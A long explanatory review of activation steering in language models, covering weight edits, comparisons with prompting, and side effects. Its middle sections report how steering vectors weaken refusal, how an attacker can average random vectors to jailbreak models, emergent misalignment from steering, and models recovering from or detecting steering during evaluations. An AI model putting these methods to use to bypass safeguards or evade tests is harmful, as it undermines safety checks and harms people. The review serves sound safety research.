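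The last step of an MLP multiplies a list of neuron activations, x, by a weight matrix, W. The layer then adds the result, Wx, to the token's running sum. Suppose an editor replaces W with W + αvuᵀ, where v and u are vectors and vuᵀ is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is vᵢuⱼ. The output becomes

(W + αvuᵀ)x = Wx + αv(uᵀx) = Wx + α(u·x)v

because uᵀx is a single number, the weighted sum u·x. The edited layer therefore adds everything it added before, plus α(u·x) times v. This is the steering rule, with v as the concept vector and α(u·x) as the strength. In ordinary steering, the researcher fixes the strength in advance. Here, u measures something in the current activations, and the strength rises or falls in proportion to it.

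In Astra's edit, v is the looping direction. Column j of W is the fixed vector wⱼ that neuron j adds when it is active, and Astra replaced it with

wⱼ − 6(v·wⱼ)v

for each of the 64 chosen neurons. In the formula above, this means that α is −6, uⱼ is v·wⱼ for the chosen neurons, and uⱼ is zero for the rest. The product u·x then measures how strongly the chosen neurons are pushing the model towards looping at that moment, and the edit subtracts six times that amount.

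Suppose the chosen neurons together add (2, 1), and the looping direction is (0.6, 0.8). Their push towards looping is 2. The edit subtracts 6 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (7.2, 9.6), leaving (−5.2, −8.6). The component along the looping direction is now −10, which is a push of 10 away from looping. With a factor of 1 instead of 6, the component would be zero, as in directional ablation. The edit changes nothing if the neurons have no component along the looping direction, and it turns a push away from looping into a push towards it. The choice of neurons therefore matters, and Astra chose those that pushed hardest towards looping on repetitive text.

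Any weight change of the form αvuᵀ, including rank-one LoRA fine-tuning, is equivalent to this kind of steering. An MLP normally works in a similar way, which is why Shone and Dunlap call each neuron a "context-gated steering vector". The stronger reason to classify Astra's edit as steering is that its direction was found with a standard steering method, taking the difference in means between contrasting texts.

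In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the post's summary makes it sound as if Astra fixed Qwen just by looking at its raw weights. Astra actually wrote programs and tested the results, as a human engineer might. It did read raw weights without tools in some other experiments, but only on networks with at most 172,000 weights.

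*Steer2Edit* (2026) makes the reverse conversion, turning existing steering vectors into weight edits without training, so the model needs no extra step while it runs. At equal performance on other tasks, these edits improved safety by 17.2% and truthfulness by 9.8% over the strongest steering baseline, and shortened the model's reasoning by 12.2% more.

### Was it the direction or the search?

Astra found the looping direction in about 15 minutes, according to Barry, and spent about eight hours choosing the neurons and the strength. In Astra's trials on practice problems, the unedited model solved about 9%. Removing the looping direction from every neuron's output in the two layers raised this to 33%, and tripling the strength raised it to 48%. Restricting the edit to 64 neurons per layer at strength 6 gave 55%. Using a random direction gave only 12.5%, so the gain depended on the choice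 of direction.

Barry replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a standard method for minimising a sum under linear constraints. It looks for the u with the smallest total of absolute values that satisfies

u·x ≤ −δ for tokens inside a loop, and |u·x| ≤ ε for tokens in productive reasoning

Here the strength is u·x, so a negative value pushes away from looping. The first condition requires a push of at least δ during loops, and the second keeps the steering close to zero otherwise. In practice, no u meets every condition, so the program penalises violations. Minimising absolute values also makes most entries of u zero, which selects the neurons automatically.

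The resulting edit changed only eight neurons per layer. Barry tested it against Astra's edit on new problems.

| Version of Qwen3.5-0.8B | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | 0 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |
| Linear program, Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Linear program, direction from Qwen's own outputs | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |

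The last row is relevant to Wang and colleagues' finding that Astra's invented texts worked substantially better than Qwen's real outputs. In Barry's test, the difference on MATH-500 was only four points. Choosing the strength and neurons well may compensate for a less precise direction. Wang and colleagues also improved Astra's edit by keeping its direction and training u.

In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) added a comparison with fine-tuning. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, for two to nine minutes on one graphics processor. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training randomly chosen weights gave an accuracy of 16.3%.

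This fine-tuning was also a form of steering. The gradient concentrated the changes on parts of the first three layers whose input hardly varies from token to token. If u·x is about 3 for every token, then α(u·x)v is always about 3αv, which is ordinary steering at a fixed strength. Adding three fixed vectors to the unedited model gave the same accuracy as editing only those parts.

Which edit scored higher depended on how many tokens the model had to reason with. At 4,096 tokens, Syed's edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%. At 32,768 tokens, Astra's scored 52.1% and Syed's about 46%. Combining Astra's edit with Syed's at half strength raised the score to 62.2% and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. This suggests the two edits have at least partly different effects, even though both reduce looping.

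### Drawing out an ability or adding one

Steering seems to have removed an obstacle for Qwen rather than taught it mathematics. Takehi and colleagues describe their edit this way, and their control experiment supports them. They gave Astra the same task with Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely loops, and Gemma's MATH-500 score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best. Syed's training examples were Qwen's own correct answers to practice problems, and 50 were enough. Qwen could already produce correct solutions, and training made it finish them more often.

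Takehi and colleagues ran Astra only once at each limit on model runs, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*. The results were erratic. With a limit of 25 runs instead of 50, the MATH-500 score reached only 14.1%, and the IFEval score was lower than with a limit of 10. Maier also notes that the test didn't compare the edit with ways to stop loops that take less compute, such as changing the settings for choosing the next token. The test did use one common remedy, a penalty on tokens that have already appeared, but Qwen still looped. The scores don't show whether a better prompt could have matched the edit.

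Work on less widely spoken languages compares steering with prompting and tests steering as an addition to a prompt. In *Want Better Synthetic Data?*, Cegin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) had four open-weight models write labelled examples in 11 languages, including Amharic, Maltese and Sundanese. They trained small classifiers on these examples to recognise topics or sentiment, then tested the classifiers on text written by people.

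The experiments used two kinds of vector. A language vector is the average activation for one language minus the average for the others. A quality vector is the average activation on text written by people minus the average on machine back-translations of the same text, which tend to be less natural.

Steering improved the classifiers' F1 score by an average of 1.7 to 4.6 points across the languages when the prompt contained no examples, depending on the model, layer and vector. The gain was 0.7 to 3.0 points when the prompt contained examples in the language. Individual results varied much more. A quality vector raised the score for Amharic by 13.1 points on Llama-3.1-8B without examples, while a language vector lowered it by 3.4 points on Gemma-2-9B with examples.

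Part of the gain may come from choosing the best steering strength. Cegin and colleagues generated data at four strengths and used a validation set to pick the best result for each combination. Even without steering, generating four datasets and keeping the best would probably give better results than generating one. A stricter comparison would also pick the best of four unsteered datasets.

Steering at early layers also made the generated examples more diverse. This more varied text may explain why the classifiers improved, even if the models learned nothing new about Amharic or Maltese. This fits the *Science* researchers' view, as quoted by UC San Diego, that "models know more than they express in responses".

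Developers could test this view by sampling the unsteered model many times on problems it has solved only when steered. If some of the samples are correct, steering has made an existing ability more reliable. If none are correct, even in thousands of attempts, it is more likely that steering added a new ability, though the unsteered model could still have the ability and show it too rarely to be detected.

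### Why the results disagree

The best-supported explanation for the apparent conflict is that the better method depends on the task. Xenos and colleagues kept the models and methods the same, and the better method still changed between AxBench and the other tests. However, their experiment can't fully separate the effect of the task from that of the prompt, because a short instruction may work better for a list of topics than for truthfulness.

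Tuning has a large effect on steering, but it doesn't explain the whole gap between steering and prompting on AxBench. When Wu, Yu and colleagues changed the training and searched for better settings, vectors trained by gradient descent went from nearly useless to respectable, but they still trailed prompting on every model larger than 2 billion parameters. Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest that letting the steering strength vary between tokens may close the rest of the gap.

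There is less evidence on whether the quality of the prompt matters. On Gemma-2-9B, AxBench's model-written prompts scored 1.07, and Xenos and colleagues' short instruction scored 1.03. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and selections of data, but it gives no sign that prompting led on AxBench because the prompts were elaborate. Elaborate prompts might matter more for truthfulness, where the short instruction backfired. To find out, researchers would have to put as much effort into the prompts as into the vectors, for example by trying 14 prompts for each concept and choosing the best on the same practice instructions.

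The *Science* paper found larger models more steerable, but that can't explain the conflict, because AxBench scores show that larger models also respond better to prompts. Prompting's lead over the best RePS vector went from slightly negative on Gemma-2-2B to 0.18 points on Gemma-2-9B. It was 0.26 on Gemma-3-12B and 0.28 on Gemma-3-27B, although those tests used fewer concepts and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens instead of 128.

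## What goes wrong when a model is steered?

A concept vector that works on average may do nothing on some prompts and have the opposite of the intended effect on others. It can also change behaviour unrelated to the concept. The best-documented side effect is that steered models refuse fewer harmful requests, even when the vector represents something harmless, such as a data format. Some models also partly recover from steering while still writing an answer.

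### Vectors that backfire on some prompts

In *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested how reliably steering vectors work, using the difference-in-means method of Panickssery and colleagues. A vector's effect varied greatly from prompt to prompt. For many behaviours, no layer or strength gave reliable steering, and sometimes adding the vector reduced the behaviour it was meant to increase. Some of the apparent success came from biases related to the test format, such as the model's preference for one answer letter over another.

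Average scores can hide these failures. Suppose a vector raises a behaviour score by 2 points on 80 prompts and lowers it by 2 points on another 20. The average still rises by 1.2 points, although the vector backfires on one prompt in five.

Such reversals can happen because a difference-in-means vector is an average. Suppose three pairs of contrasting prompts give the activation differences (4, 0), (4, 1) and (−2, 2), whose average is (2, 1). The first two differences point roughly the same way as the average. The third points partly against it, since their dot product is −2 × 2 + 2 × 1 = −2. On prompts like those in the third pair, adding the average vector moves the activation away from the concept.

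Later work supports this explanation. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study that links the reliability of steering to how well the activation differences agree. Robertson and colleagues found that a concept is harder to steer if its direction changes from one question to the next. In the early research, vectors that worked on familiar kinds of prompts also tended to work on new ones, so a small test can expose many bad vectors before anyone relies on them.

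### A narrow range of useful strengths

A 2025 replication of the Golden Gate demonstration tried to steer Llama-3.1-8B towards talking about the Eiffel Tower by adding a sparse autoencoder feature at layer 15 of 32. At low strengths, the model answered normally and never mentioned the tower. It began mentioning the tower when the added vector was about half as long as a typical activation at that layer, but its answers also became less fluent and less relevant. At higher strengths, it produced little except repeated letters.

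The right strength also depended on the prompt. When asked who it was, the model described itself as a large metal structure at strength 8 and produced gibberish at 11. When it was asked for business ideas, steering had no obvious effect at 8, but at 11 the model brought up the tower.

At the best strength, the answers averaged about 0.75 for including the concept, 1.5 for following the instruction and 1 for fluency, each out of 2. The harmonic mean of these averages is 1, but the harmonic means of the individual answers averaged only about 0.45. On this scale, which AxBench also uses, any answer without a zero has a harmonic mean of at least 1, so more than half of the answers must have scored zero on at least one measure.

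Clamping the tower feature in Llama worked better than adding it, but a plain instruction in the system prompt worked better than either. Llama nearly always produced gibberish at about four times the feature's maximum, whereas Anthropic had clamped Claude's bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum. Nobody outside Anthropic knows why Claude could be steered so much more strongly without producing gibberish.

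Steering can lower the quality of answers even when they remain readable. Stickland and colleagues found in 2024 that steering sometimes hurt a model's answers to complex questions as much as halving the computing power used to train it would have.

### Random vectors weaken refusal

A loss of safety may be harder to notice than gibberish. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) measured how steering with vectors unrelated to refusal affects refusal. They tested Llama, Qwen and Falcon models with 3 to 70 billion parameters on the 100 harmful prompts in JailbreakBench, which cover ten kinds of harm. Without steering, the models complied with none of the prompts.

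The researchers then drew random vectors and added each one at a single layer, usually the middle one, throughout the prompt and the answer. They set the strength as a multiple of the average activation's length. A model judge labelled each answer safe or unsafe, with gibberish counting as safe, and people who checked its "unsafe" labels found that 94% were correct. Random vectors raised the rate of harmful answers from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and prompt.

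The most detailed tests used 1,000 random vectors on all 100 prompts. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers 4.6% of the time at a steering strength of 0.75, and Qwen2.5-7B did so 3.8% of the time at 0.5. Llama's rate was 13% for fraud and deception but only 0.1% for sexual content. Llama's accuracy on the general knowledge test MMLU fell by less than one percentage point at the same strength, so a developer who checked only for lost ability would not have noticed the harmful answers.

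Developers are unlikely to deploy a random vector, so Korznikov and colleagues also steered Llama-3.1-8B with 1,000 sparse autoencoder features. Across the full set of prompts, 4.6% of answers were harmful, the same as with random vectors, so features with harmless meanings were no safer or more dangerous overall. One of the most harmful features represented modal verbs such as "might", and steering with it stopped the model from refusing 35 of the 100 prompts.

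Of the 1,000 features, 817 broke refusal on at least one prompt and 353 on at least five. Counts this high can arise even when each feature rarely succeeds. If every feature had the same 4.6% chance of success on every prompt, about 99% would succeed at least once and nearly half at least five times. The real features' success rates varied more than that, and 183 features never succeeded.

Dangerous features would still be hard to screen out, because a feature that broke refusal for one kind of request often didn't break it for others. A developer who tested a feature on a few harmful prompts could easily miss the kinds of request it affects.

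The researchers also tried a feature for "brand identity" through Goodfire's public steering service, with its default settings. When they asked for a scam email, the model said it would not write one and then wrote it.

An attacker with access to such a service could do much more damage. Korznikov and colleagues chose the steering strength that worked best on a single bomb-making prompt, collected 20 random vectors that made the model answer it, and averaged them. On the other 99 prompts, the average vector was about four times as effective as random ones. Falcon3-7B's rate of harmful answers rose from 5.7% to 63.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B's roughly doubled to 50.4%. On Qwen2.5-32B, however, the average vector did worse than random vectors. The method requires neither the model's weights nor any examples of harmful answers.

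### Useful vectors that make jailbreaks easier

Developers are more likely to use a vector that makes a model more helpful. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) tested two such vectors on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, models from 2023 and 2024. One vector made the models more compliant, and was learned from harmless instructions paired with refusing and complying replies. The other made them answer in JSON, a format that software can read.

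Both vectors worked as intended on Gemma. The compliance vector cut its refusal rate on harmless prompts from 18% to 1%, and the JSON vector raised its share of valid JSON from 69% to 81%. But the compliance vector also raised the share of HarmBench's harmful requests that Llama-3 answered from 2% to 38.5%, without a jailbreak. The JSON vector raised the share that Llama-2 answered from 0% to 11.5%.

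The result for the compliance vector is unsurprising, since it is a refusal vector with its sign reversed. The result for the JSON vector is more worrying because that vector's purpose is unrelated to refusal.

The researchers then attacked the steered models with three programs that rewrite a harmful request until the model answers it. The attacker could only send prompts, not control the steering. The table shows the attacks' success rates on Llama-2.

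| Attack | Requests | No steering | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoP | 400 | 77% | 95% | 89% |
| PAIR | 50 | 10% | 20% | 14% |
| TAP | 50 | 20% | 34% | 26% |

The first row is the strongest evidence. With the JSON vector, PAIR succeeded on two more of the 50 requests, a difference that could easily be chance.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that steering weakens refusals mainly by changing the start of the answer. A model that refuses usually begins with an apology, and one that begins another way, such as with the opening bracket of a JSON object, tends to go on to help. Steering changed the models' token probabilities most in the first few tokens, which supports this explanation.

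They also describe how a vector could interfere with the recognition of harm. Suppose a model refuses when the score w·h is high enough, where h is the activation and w is a direction for harmfulness. Steering changes the score to

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

If w·v is negative, steering makes every harmful request look slightly less harmful to the model, which then no longer refuses those near the threshold. On a two-dimensional map of activations, steering with either vector moved about 60% of harmful prompts to the harmless side. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the mapping method, t-SNE, distorts distances and the researchers drew the boundary on the map. A prompt that crosses that boundary may not have crossed any boundary the model uses.

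As a partial remedy, the researchers learned a compliance vector from both harmful and harmless prompts, which reduced the damage in early tests. They also advise developers to repeat safety tests on the steered model whenever they change the vector, the layer or the strength.

### Does overlap with the refusal direction explain the damage?

Li and colleagues tested difference-in-means vectors for traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50. For example, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers to 4% of requests without steering and 42% when steered towards self-awareness. Adding a simple jailbreak template raised the rate to 80%.

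A trait's meaning was a poor predictor of how steering towards it would affect jailbreaks. Steering towards sycophancy generally made jailbreaks easier, as one might expect, but steering towards coordination with other AIs made them harder. The cosine similarity between the vector and the model's refusal direction was a better predictor. In five of the six models, this similarity had a correlation of −0.92 to −0.95 with the change in jailbreak success, so vectors that pointed away from the refusal direction weakened refusal. The smallest model showed no such pattern.

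The effect was also stronger in larger Qwen models. Each 0.1 drop in cosine similarity went with about 13 more points of jailbreak success per unit of steering strength in the 7-billion-parameter model, and 19 more in the 32-billion-parameter model. However, the vectors kept their original lengths, so longer vectors in the larger models could explain some of the trend.

If the refusal component in each vector caused the damage, removing it before adding the vector should have prevented most of that damage, but it reduced the average change in jailbreak success by only 11–25%. The overlap is therefore much more useful for predicting the damage than for explaining it. Li and colleagues point out that refusal may involve several directions, so a vector could still affect the others, and that later layers may restore the removed component.

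The results for random vectors and sparse autoencoder features are even harder to attribute to overlap. Korznikov and colleagues found that the harmful features had almost no overlap with the refusal direction. Random vectors also tend to have little overlap with it, because Llama-3.1-8B's activations contain 4,096 numbers and the cosine similarity between a random vector and any given direction is then typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Steering with a random vector at a strength of 0.75 therefore moves the activation along the refusal direction by only about 1.2% of the activation's length.

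Both findings could be right, because the experiments steer the model in different ways. A vector for a trait may point substantially towards or away from refusal, and its effect then depends on the direction. A random vector at least half as long as the activation may instead disrupt the processing that produces a refusal. This would fit the finding that random vectors did the most damage in early and middle layers, before a refusal has fully formed.

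### Repairing a vector

Li and Kasneci, who also worked on the overlap study, later proposed a repair in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (2026). They argue that most of the damage comes from a part of the vector that contributes little to its intended effect. They search for the direction of this part, rather than assuming it is the refusal direction, and subtract the vector's component along it.

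The search balances three losses. The safety loss measures how much less likely the steered model is than the original to use words of refusal when it receives a harmful prompt. The effect loss measures how far the repaired vector's outputs depart from those of the original vector on prompts that bring out the target behaviour. The false-refusal loss measures any increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The researchers minimise

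safety loss + λ₁ × (effect loss − tolerance) + λ₂ × false-refusal loss

and adjust λ₁ and λ₂ during training. If the effect loss exceeds its tolerance, λ₁ rises, and the search puts more weight on preserving the effect. If the loss is within its tolerance, λ₁ falls, and the search can concentrate on safety. The weight λ₂ works in the same way with a tolerance of zero.

The repair was trained on plain harmful prompts and three simple jailbreak templates, then tested on these and three more advanced attacks. The table shows average attack success when the model is steered with vectors for corrigibility (acceptance of human correction), power-seeking and self-awareness at strength 1.

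| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Refusal component removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned component removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The repair removed more than 90% of the increase on Llama and made both Qwen models safer than they were without steering. It also worked on the unfamiliar attacks. In Llama's worst case, the attack success rate fell from 51.2% to 8.3%, still above the unsteered worst case of 4.7%.

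The repaired vectors also kept most of their intended effect, averaging 88% of the original effect on Qwen2.5-14B, 105% on Qwen2.5-7B and 113% on Llama. Refusals of ordinary harmless prompts hardly changed, but on XSTest, whose harmless prompts sound dangerous, the repair raised Llama's refusals by up to about 4 points compared with the original vector.

Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful and useful parts of a vector are largely separable. The improvement over the unsteered Qwen models suggests that subtraction does more than remove the harmful part, since removal alone should at best restore the original level of safety. For example, suppose the first number in a vector is its useful effect and the second is its push towards refusal. If the vector is (3, −1), subtracting its component along (0.28, −0.96), which has length one, leaves about (2.50, 0.73). The vector keeps 83% of its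 useful effect but pushes towards refusal instead of away from it.

This doesn't matter to a developer who only wants a safer vector, as long as the model doesn't start refusing harmless requests. The limits on the search prevent that. When the researchers removed both limits for one vector on Llama, false refusals rose by 50 percentage points. The repair needs a set of harmful prompts and a separate training run for each vector, and the main tests covered only three traits. It is still unclear whether the repair works for the random vectors and autoencoder features that barely overlap with refusal.

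### Broad misalignment from a narrow vector

A vector learned from one kind of bad behaviour can cause others. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, started with Qwen3.5-27B, a much newer model than those in the refusal studies. They fine-tuned a copy on insecure code, ran both versions on the same 6,000 programming requests and recorded the activations. Their vector at each layer was

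average activation of the fine-tuned model − average activation of the original

Adding the vectors to the original model at strength 3 made it give harmful answers in all 16 categories of two benchmarks, including fraud, malware and political campaigning. Without them, it gave hardly any. Vectors from models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports had similar effects.

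The steered model gave more coherent harmful answers than the fine-tuned copy, and fewer of them contained irrelevant code. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that steering can be more dangerous than fine-tuning. But at strength 1 the vector adds the full average shift that fine-tuning produced at that layer, so strength 3 adds three times as much. A fairer comparison would match the size of the two changes or train the copy longer.

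Harmful answers became more common as the steering strength rose, then less common as the text became incoherent. A developer who tested only a high strength could therefore see few harmful answers and wrongly conclude that the model was safe.

The benchmarks consist of harmful requests, so they mainly show that the vector weakened refusal. Emergent misalignment usually also means a model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Cao and colleagues cite better evidence for this from Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), who found that vectors trained to make a model write vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions.

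Both studies began with examples of bad behaviour, so neither shows that a harmless vector can cause broad misalignment. The danger matters more for developers who collect vectors from many sources and add them on demand, because a vector from a badly fine-tuned model may change much more of a model's behaviour than its label suggests.

### Side effects beyond refusal

Most studies of side effects check refusal, truthfulness or general ability. In *SteeringControl*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025) assembled 17 datasets to look for other side effects. Seven measure harmful output, social bias and hallucination, which the researchers steered. The other ten measure behaviours they didn't steer, such as sycophancy, moral judgement, political views, scientific reasoning and a tendency to prolong conversations.

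They measured success as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved:

effectiveness = (score with steering − score without) / (1 − score without)

For example, raising a score from 0.6 to 0.8 gives an effectiveness of 0.5. Entanglement measures how much the scores for the other behaviours change. For political views, a shift in either direction counts as a side effect because there is no correct score.

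Siu and colleagues tested five steering methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and none was best in every case. How well steering worked and what side effects it had depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, and poor combinations caused severe side effects. A method that works well on one model may therefore work poorly on another, even for the same target behaviour.

For most methods, the researchers had already tried to exclude the most disruptive vectors by discarding any that changed the model's token probabilities on ordinary harmless prompts by more than a set amount. Significant side effects remained, which suggests that a vector can leave everyday answers almost unchanged and still alter how a model responds to a moral dilemma or a flattering user.

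### Models that recover from steering

Steering can also fail because the model compensates for it. An answer may start on the steered subject and then return to the user's question while the researcher is still adding the vector. *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* reports this recovery in Llama-3.3-70B, a model from December 2024. A reader of the post recalls that Golden Gate Claude also sometimes stopped talking about the bridge, though only briefly.

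The post argues that the problem will get worse as models get better at understanding and correcting what they have written. Steering has to be strong enough that the model can't recover from it but weak enough that the model stays coherent, and the range between these limits may shrink until no strength works. Developers who use steering to suppress evaluation awareness would then need another method.

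To test the idea, the post's author steered Gemma 3 models of several sizes towards answering "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is. The correct answer is a falcon. The vector was the activation at the word "owl" minus the activation at the word "hawk" in otherwise identical sentences. Smaller models could give the wrong answer while still solving simple programming problems. The largest models became incoherent before they called the bird an owl. The three smaller models showed the same trend on two more questions.

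This is weak evidence for a general decline. The vector came from a single pair of words, so it may reflect the quirks of that pair. The author suspects that it is unusually hard to steer a model towards a specific false fact, and that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers. If so, the large Gemma models may have been hard to mislead about birds without being hard to steer in general. Another reader reported no clear decline with a different steering method on Gemma 3 models of up to 12 billion parameters.

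Other results are mixed. Llama-3.3-70B scored well on the 512-concept test despite its reported ability to recover from steering, but the test's short answers leave a model little room to do so. Anthropic's vectors still affected Mythos Preview, a frontier model, in April 2026.

A model can recover from steering without knowing that anyone is steering it. Neural networks often compensate when researchers disable a component, and one reader suggests that resistance to steering has the same cause. Later layers could restore the missing information automatically, much as they may restore a refusal component after researchers remove it.

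### Do models notice that they are being steered?

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* describes current models as weakly able to detect when someone is steering them, but adds that fine-tuning can teach them to do it fairly easily. Later models may therefore be better at it, especially if their training happens to reward detection.

Detection is also hard to measure. A model that reports an injected concept in 20% of trials with steering has a real but unreliable ability to detect it if it makes such reports in only 1% of trials without steering, but no such ability if it makes them in 20%. Even a large difference between the two rates can mislead, because steering changes what the model says. With an "owl" vector added, a model asked to name the injected concept may answer "owl" only because the vector makes that word more likely.

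A model could also work out that something is wrong by reading its own answer. If it has mentioned owls three times in a reply about tax law, it could notice that this is odd without access to its activations. To rule this out, researchers have to ask about the steering before the concept appears in the text. Either route could matter in safety tests, because a model that infers from its strange output that someone is interfering with it has good reason to suspect a test, and developers are trying to suppress that suspicion.

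## Why does adding a fixed vector work at all?

Most explanations start from the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that models represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Chris Olah of Anthropic split it into two parts in 2024, and Hewitt quotes both. The first is that features combine by addition, so the activation for a text that gives informal feedback contains the sum of a feedback vector and an informality vector. The second is that the length of a feature's vector represents the feature's intensity. If a text is only probably about Monday, its activation contains a smaller multiple of the Monday vector than it would if the reference were clear.

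Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, write the hypothesis as

activation = β₁d₁ + β₂d₂ + …

where each d is the direction of a concept and each β measures how much of that concept is present. If activations have this form, it is no surprise that steering works. Adding αd₁ changes β₁ to β₁ + α and leaves the other terms alone, so the later layers receive what they would have received from a text with more of the first concept.

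Nothing in the design of a language model guarantees that it represents concepts as directions in its activations. The strong version of this linear representation hypothesis covers every concept a model has, and the weak version covers only some. Successful steering supports the weak version but provides little evidence about the strong one, because models may represent the concepts that resist steering in some other way.

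### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Beaglehole and colleagues raise a puzzle that the hypothesis doesn't obviously solve. They trained classifiers to tell two sets of activations apart, then used the resulting vectors to turn one kind of output into the other. English and Chinese, for example, are trivial to tell apart because they use different characters, but the researchers see "absolutely no a priori reason" why a direction that separates them should also make a model translate between them.

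A two-dimensional example shows that the best direction for detecting a concept can differ from the direction that adds it. Suppose the activations for English sentences lie on a line from (0, 0) to (10, 0), and each sentence's Chinese translation lies three units to the right and one unit up, so the Chinese sentences run from (3, 1) to (13, 1). A classifier can detect Chinese perfectly from the second number, so its direction is (0, 1), but translating a sentence requires adding (3, 1). Adding (0, 1) to the English sentence at (5, 0) gives (5, 1), which is the Chinese translation of a different sentence, the one at (2, 0). A classifier that used only the direction (3, 1) would make many mistakes, because the two languages overlap along it.

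The directions differ here because translation moves a sentence partly along the line on which sentences differ in content. If it moved every sentence straight up, (0, 1) would serve for both jobs. Bigelow and colleagues similarly assume in their derivation that the directions of different concepts are nearly at right angles, so the weights of a well-trained classifier for a concept point along that concept's own direction. Random directions in activation space are usually nearly at right angles, but concept vectors aren't random, and some, such as those for different types of refusal, overlap a great deal.

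In the example, difference in means would give (3, 1) if both sets contained the same sentences. The puzzle remains, though, because regression, which would give (0, 1), steered better than difference in means when Beaglehole and colleagues tested code translation.

The last step of a language model suggests another reason why one direction might do both jobs. This step multiplies the activation h by a fixed vector g for each token and converts the results into probabilities, so that

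log (probability of "queen" / probability of "king") = h · (g for "queen" − g for "king")

The difference between the g vectors for "queen" and "king" can therefore be used to detect which word is more likely to come next. Adding that difference to h is also the most efficient way to make "queen" more likely relative to "king". If the differences for "woman" and "man" and for other such pairs are parallel to it, a single direction works for the whole concept. Bigelow and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Park and colleagues that, under certain conditions, all the directions that make a concept more probable are parallel and match the difference-in-means vector.

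But the formula is exact only at the very end of the model, and steering works badly there, as Subramani and colleagues found with GPT-2. An explanation of steering has to cover what the layers between the point of addition and the output do with the vector.

Experiments suggest that detection and steering are related but not the same. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found, across 36 datasets about models' behaviour and personality, that steering worked better when the two sets of activations were further apart. But a vector from Karlekar and colleagues was nearly useless for detecting plural subjects and still good at changing the verb. Wang and colleagues also improved Astra's edit of Qwen by using different vectors to detect looping and to push against it.

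### One direction, four tasks

In a November 2026 note, Hewitt argues against both parts of the hypothesis. To test the claim that intensity is length, Hewitt used gradient descent to train a single vector for four tasks, each at its own steering strength. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for example when asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. At each strength, the vector steered the model towards one task and not the other three. If intensity were length, a larger multiple of the vector should have produced more of the same behaviour.

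A simple linear reading of the activation can't produce this result. If a later layer measured a task with the weights w, its reading after steering would be

w · (h + αv) = w · h + α(w · v)

which rises steadily with α, falls steadily or stays flat. It can't be high at strength 2 and low at strengths 1 and 3. Networks also contain non-linear steps, however, and very few are needed. With s as the component along the vector, three neurons of a common type can compute

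max(0, s − 1) − 2 × max(0, s − 2) + max(0, s − 3)

This is 1 when s is 2, and 0 when s is at most 1 or at least 3. A layer containing such neurons would respond only to one range of strengths.

Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered the model well for a different task. If features combine by addition, adding both vectors should have produced both tasks, but it steered the model towards a third, unrelated task. Other researchers have combined vectors successfully, so addition evidently works only for some pairs.

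Critics can object that these vectors are unnatural. Each is a long list of numbers, and gradient descent can adjust all of them to meet requirements that never arise in ordinary text. The experiments would then show what an optimiser can make a network do, but very little about how the network stores concepts.

Hewitt disagrees and sees no reason to call difference-in-means vectors or sparse autoencoder features more natural than trained ones, since an average of high-dimensional activations is itself an odd object. Hewitt also points out that trained vectors steer better, with fewer side effects. Hewitt accepts that a defender of the hypothesis may be able to define naturalness in a way that excludes the counterexamples, but says they should give that definition and show that it does. The point about better steering is the weakest part of this reply, because optimising a vector for its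 results will exploit any quirk of the later layers, natural or not.

Hewitt cites an essay by Africa (2026) that argues for using difference in means, partly because it is a natural choice. The vector is the difference between two averages of the model's own activations, and no optimiser has adjusted it to get a result. If it steers the model, the effect must come from structure that was already there. Park and colleagues' proof also gives the choice some theoretical support, as far as its conditions hold. Hewitt sees some merit in Africa's intuition, but replies that adding a difference-in-means vector doesn't necessarily leave the model in a natural state.

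Changing the strength can also change the kind of effect for vectors that weren't trained to steer. For example, Anthropic's sparse autoencoder features for risky actions sometimes caused misbehaviour at moderate strength and refusal at high strength. Hewitt's result is more extreme, with four unrelated tasks on one line.

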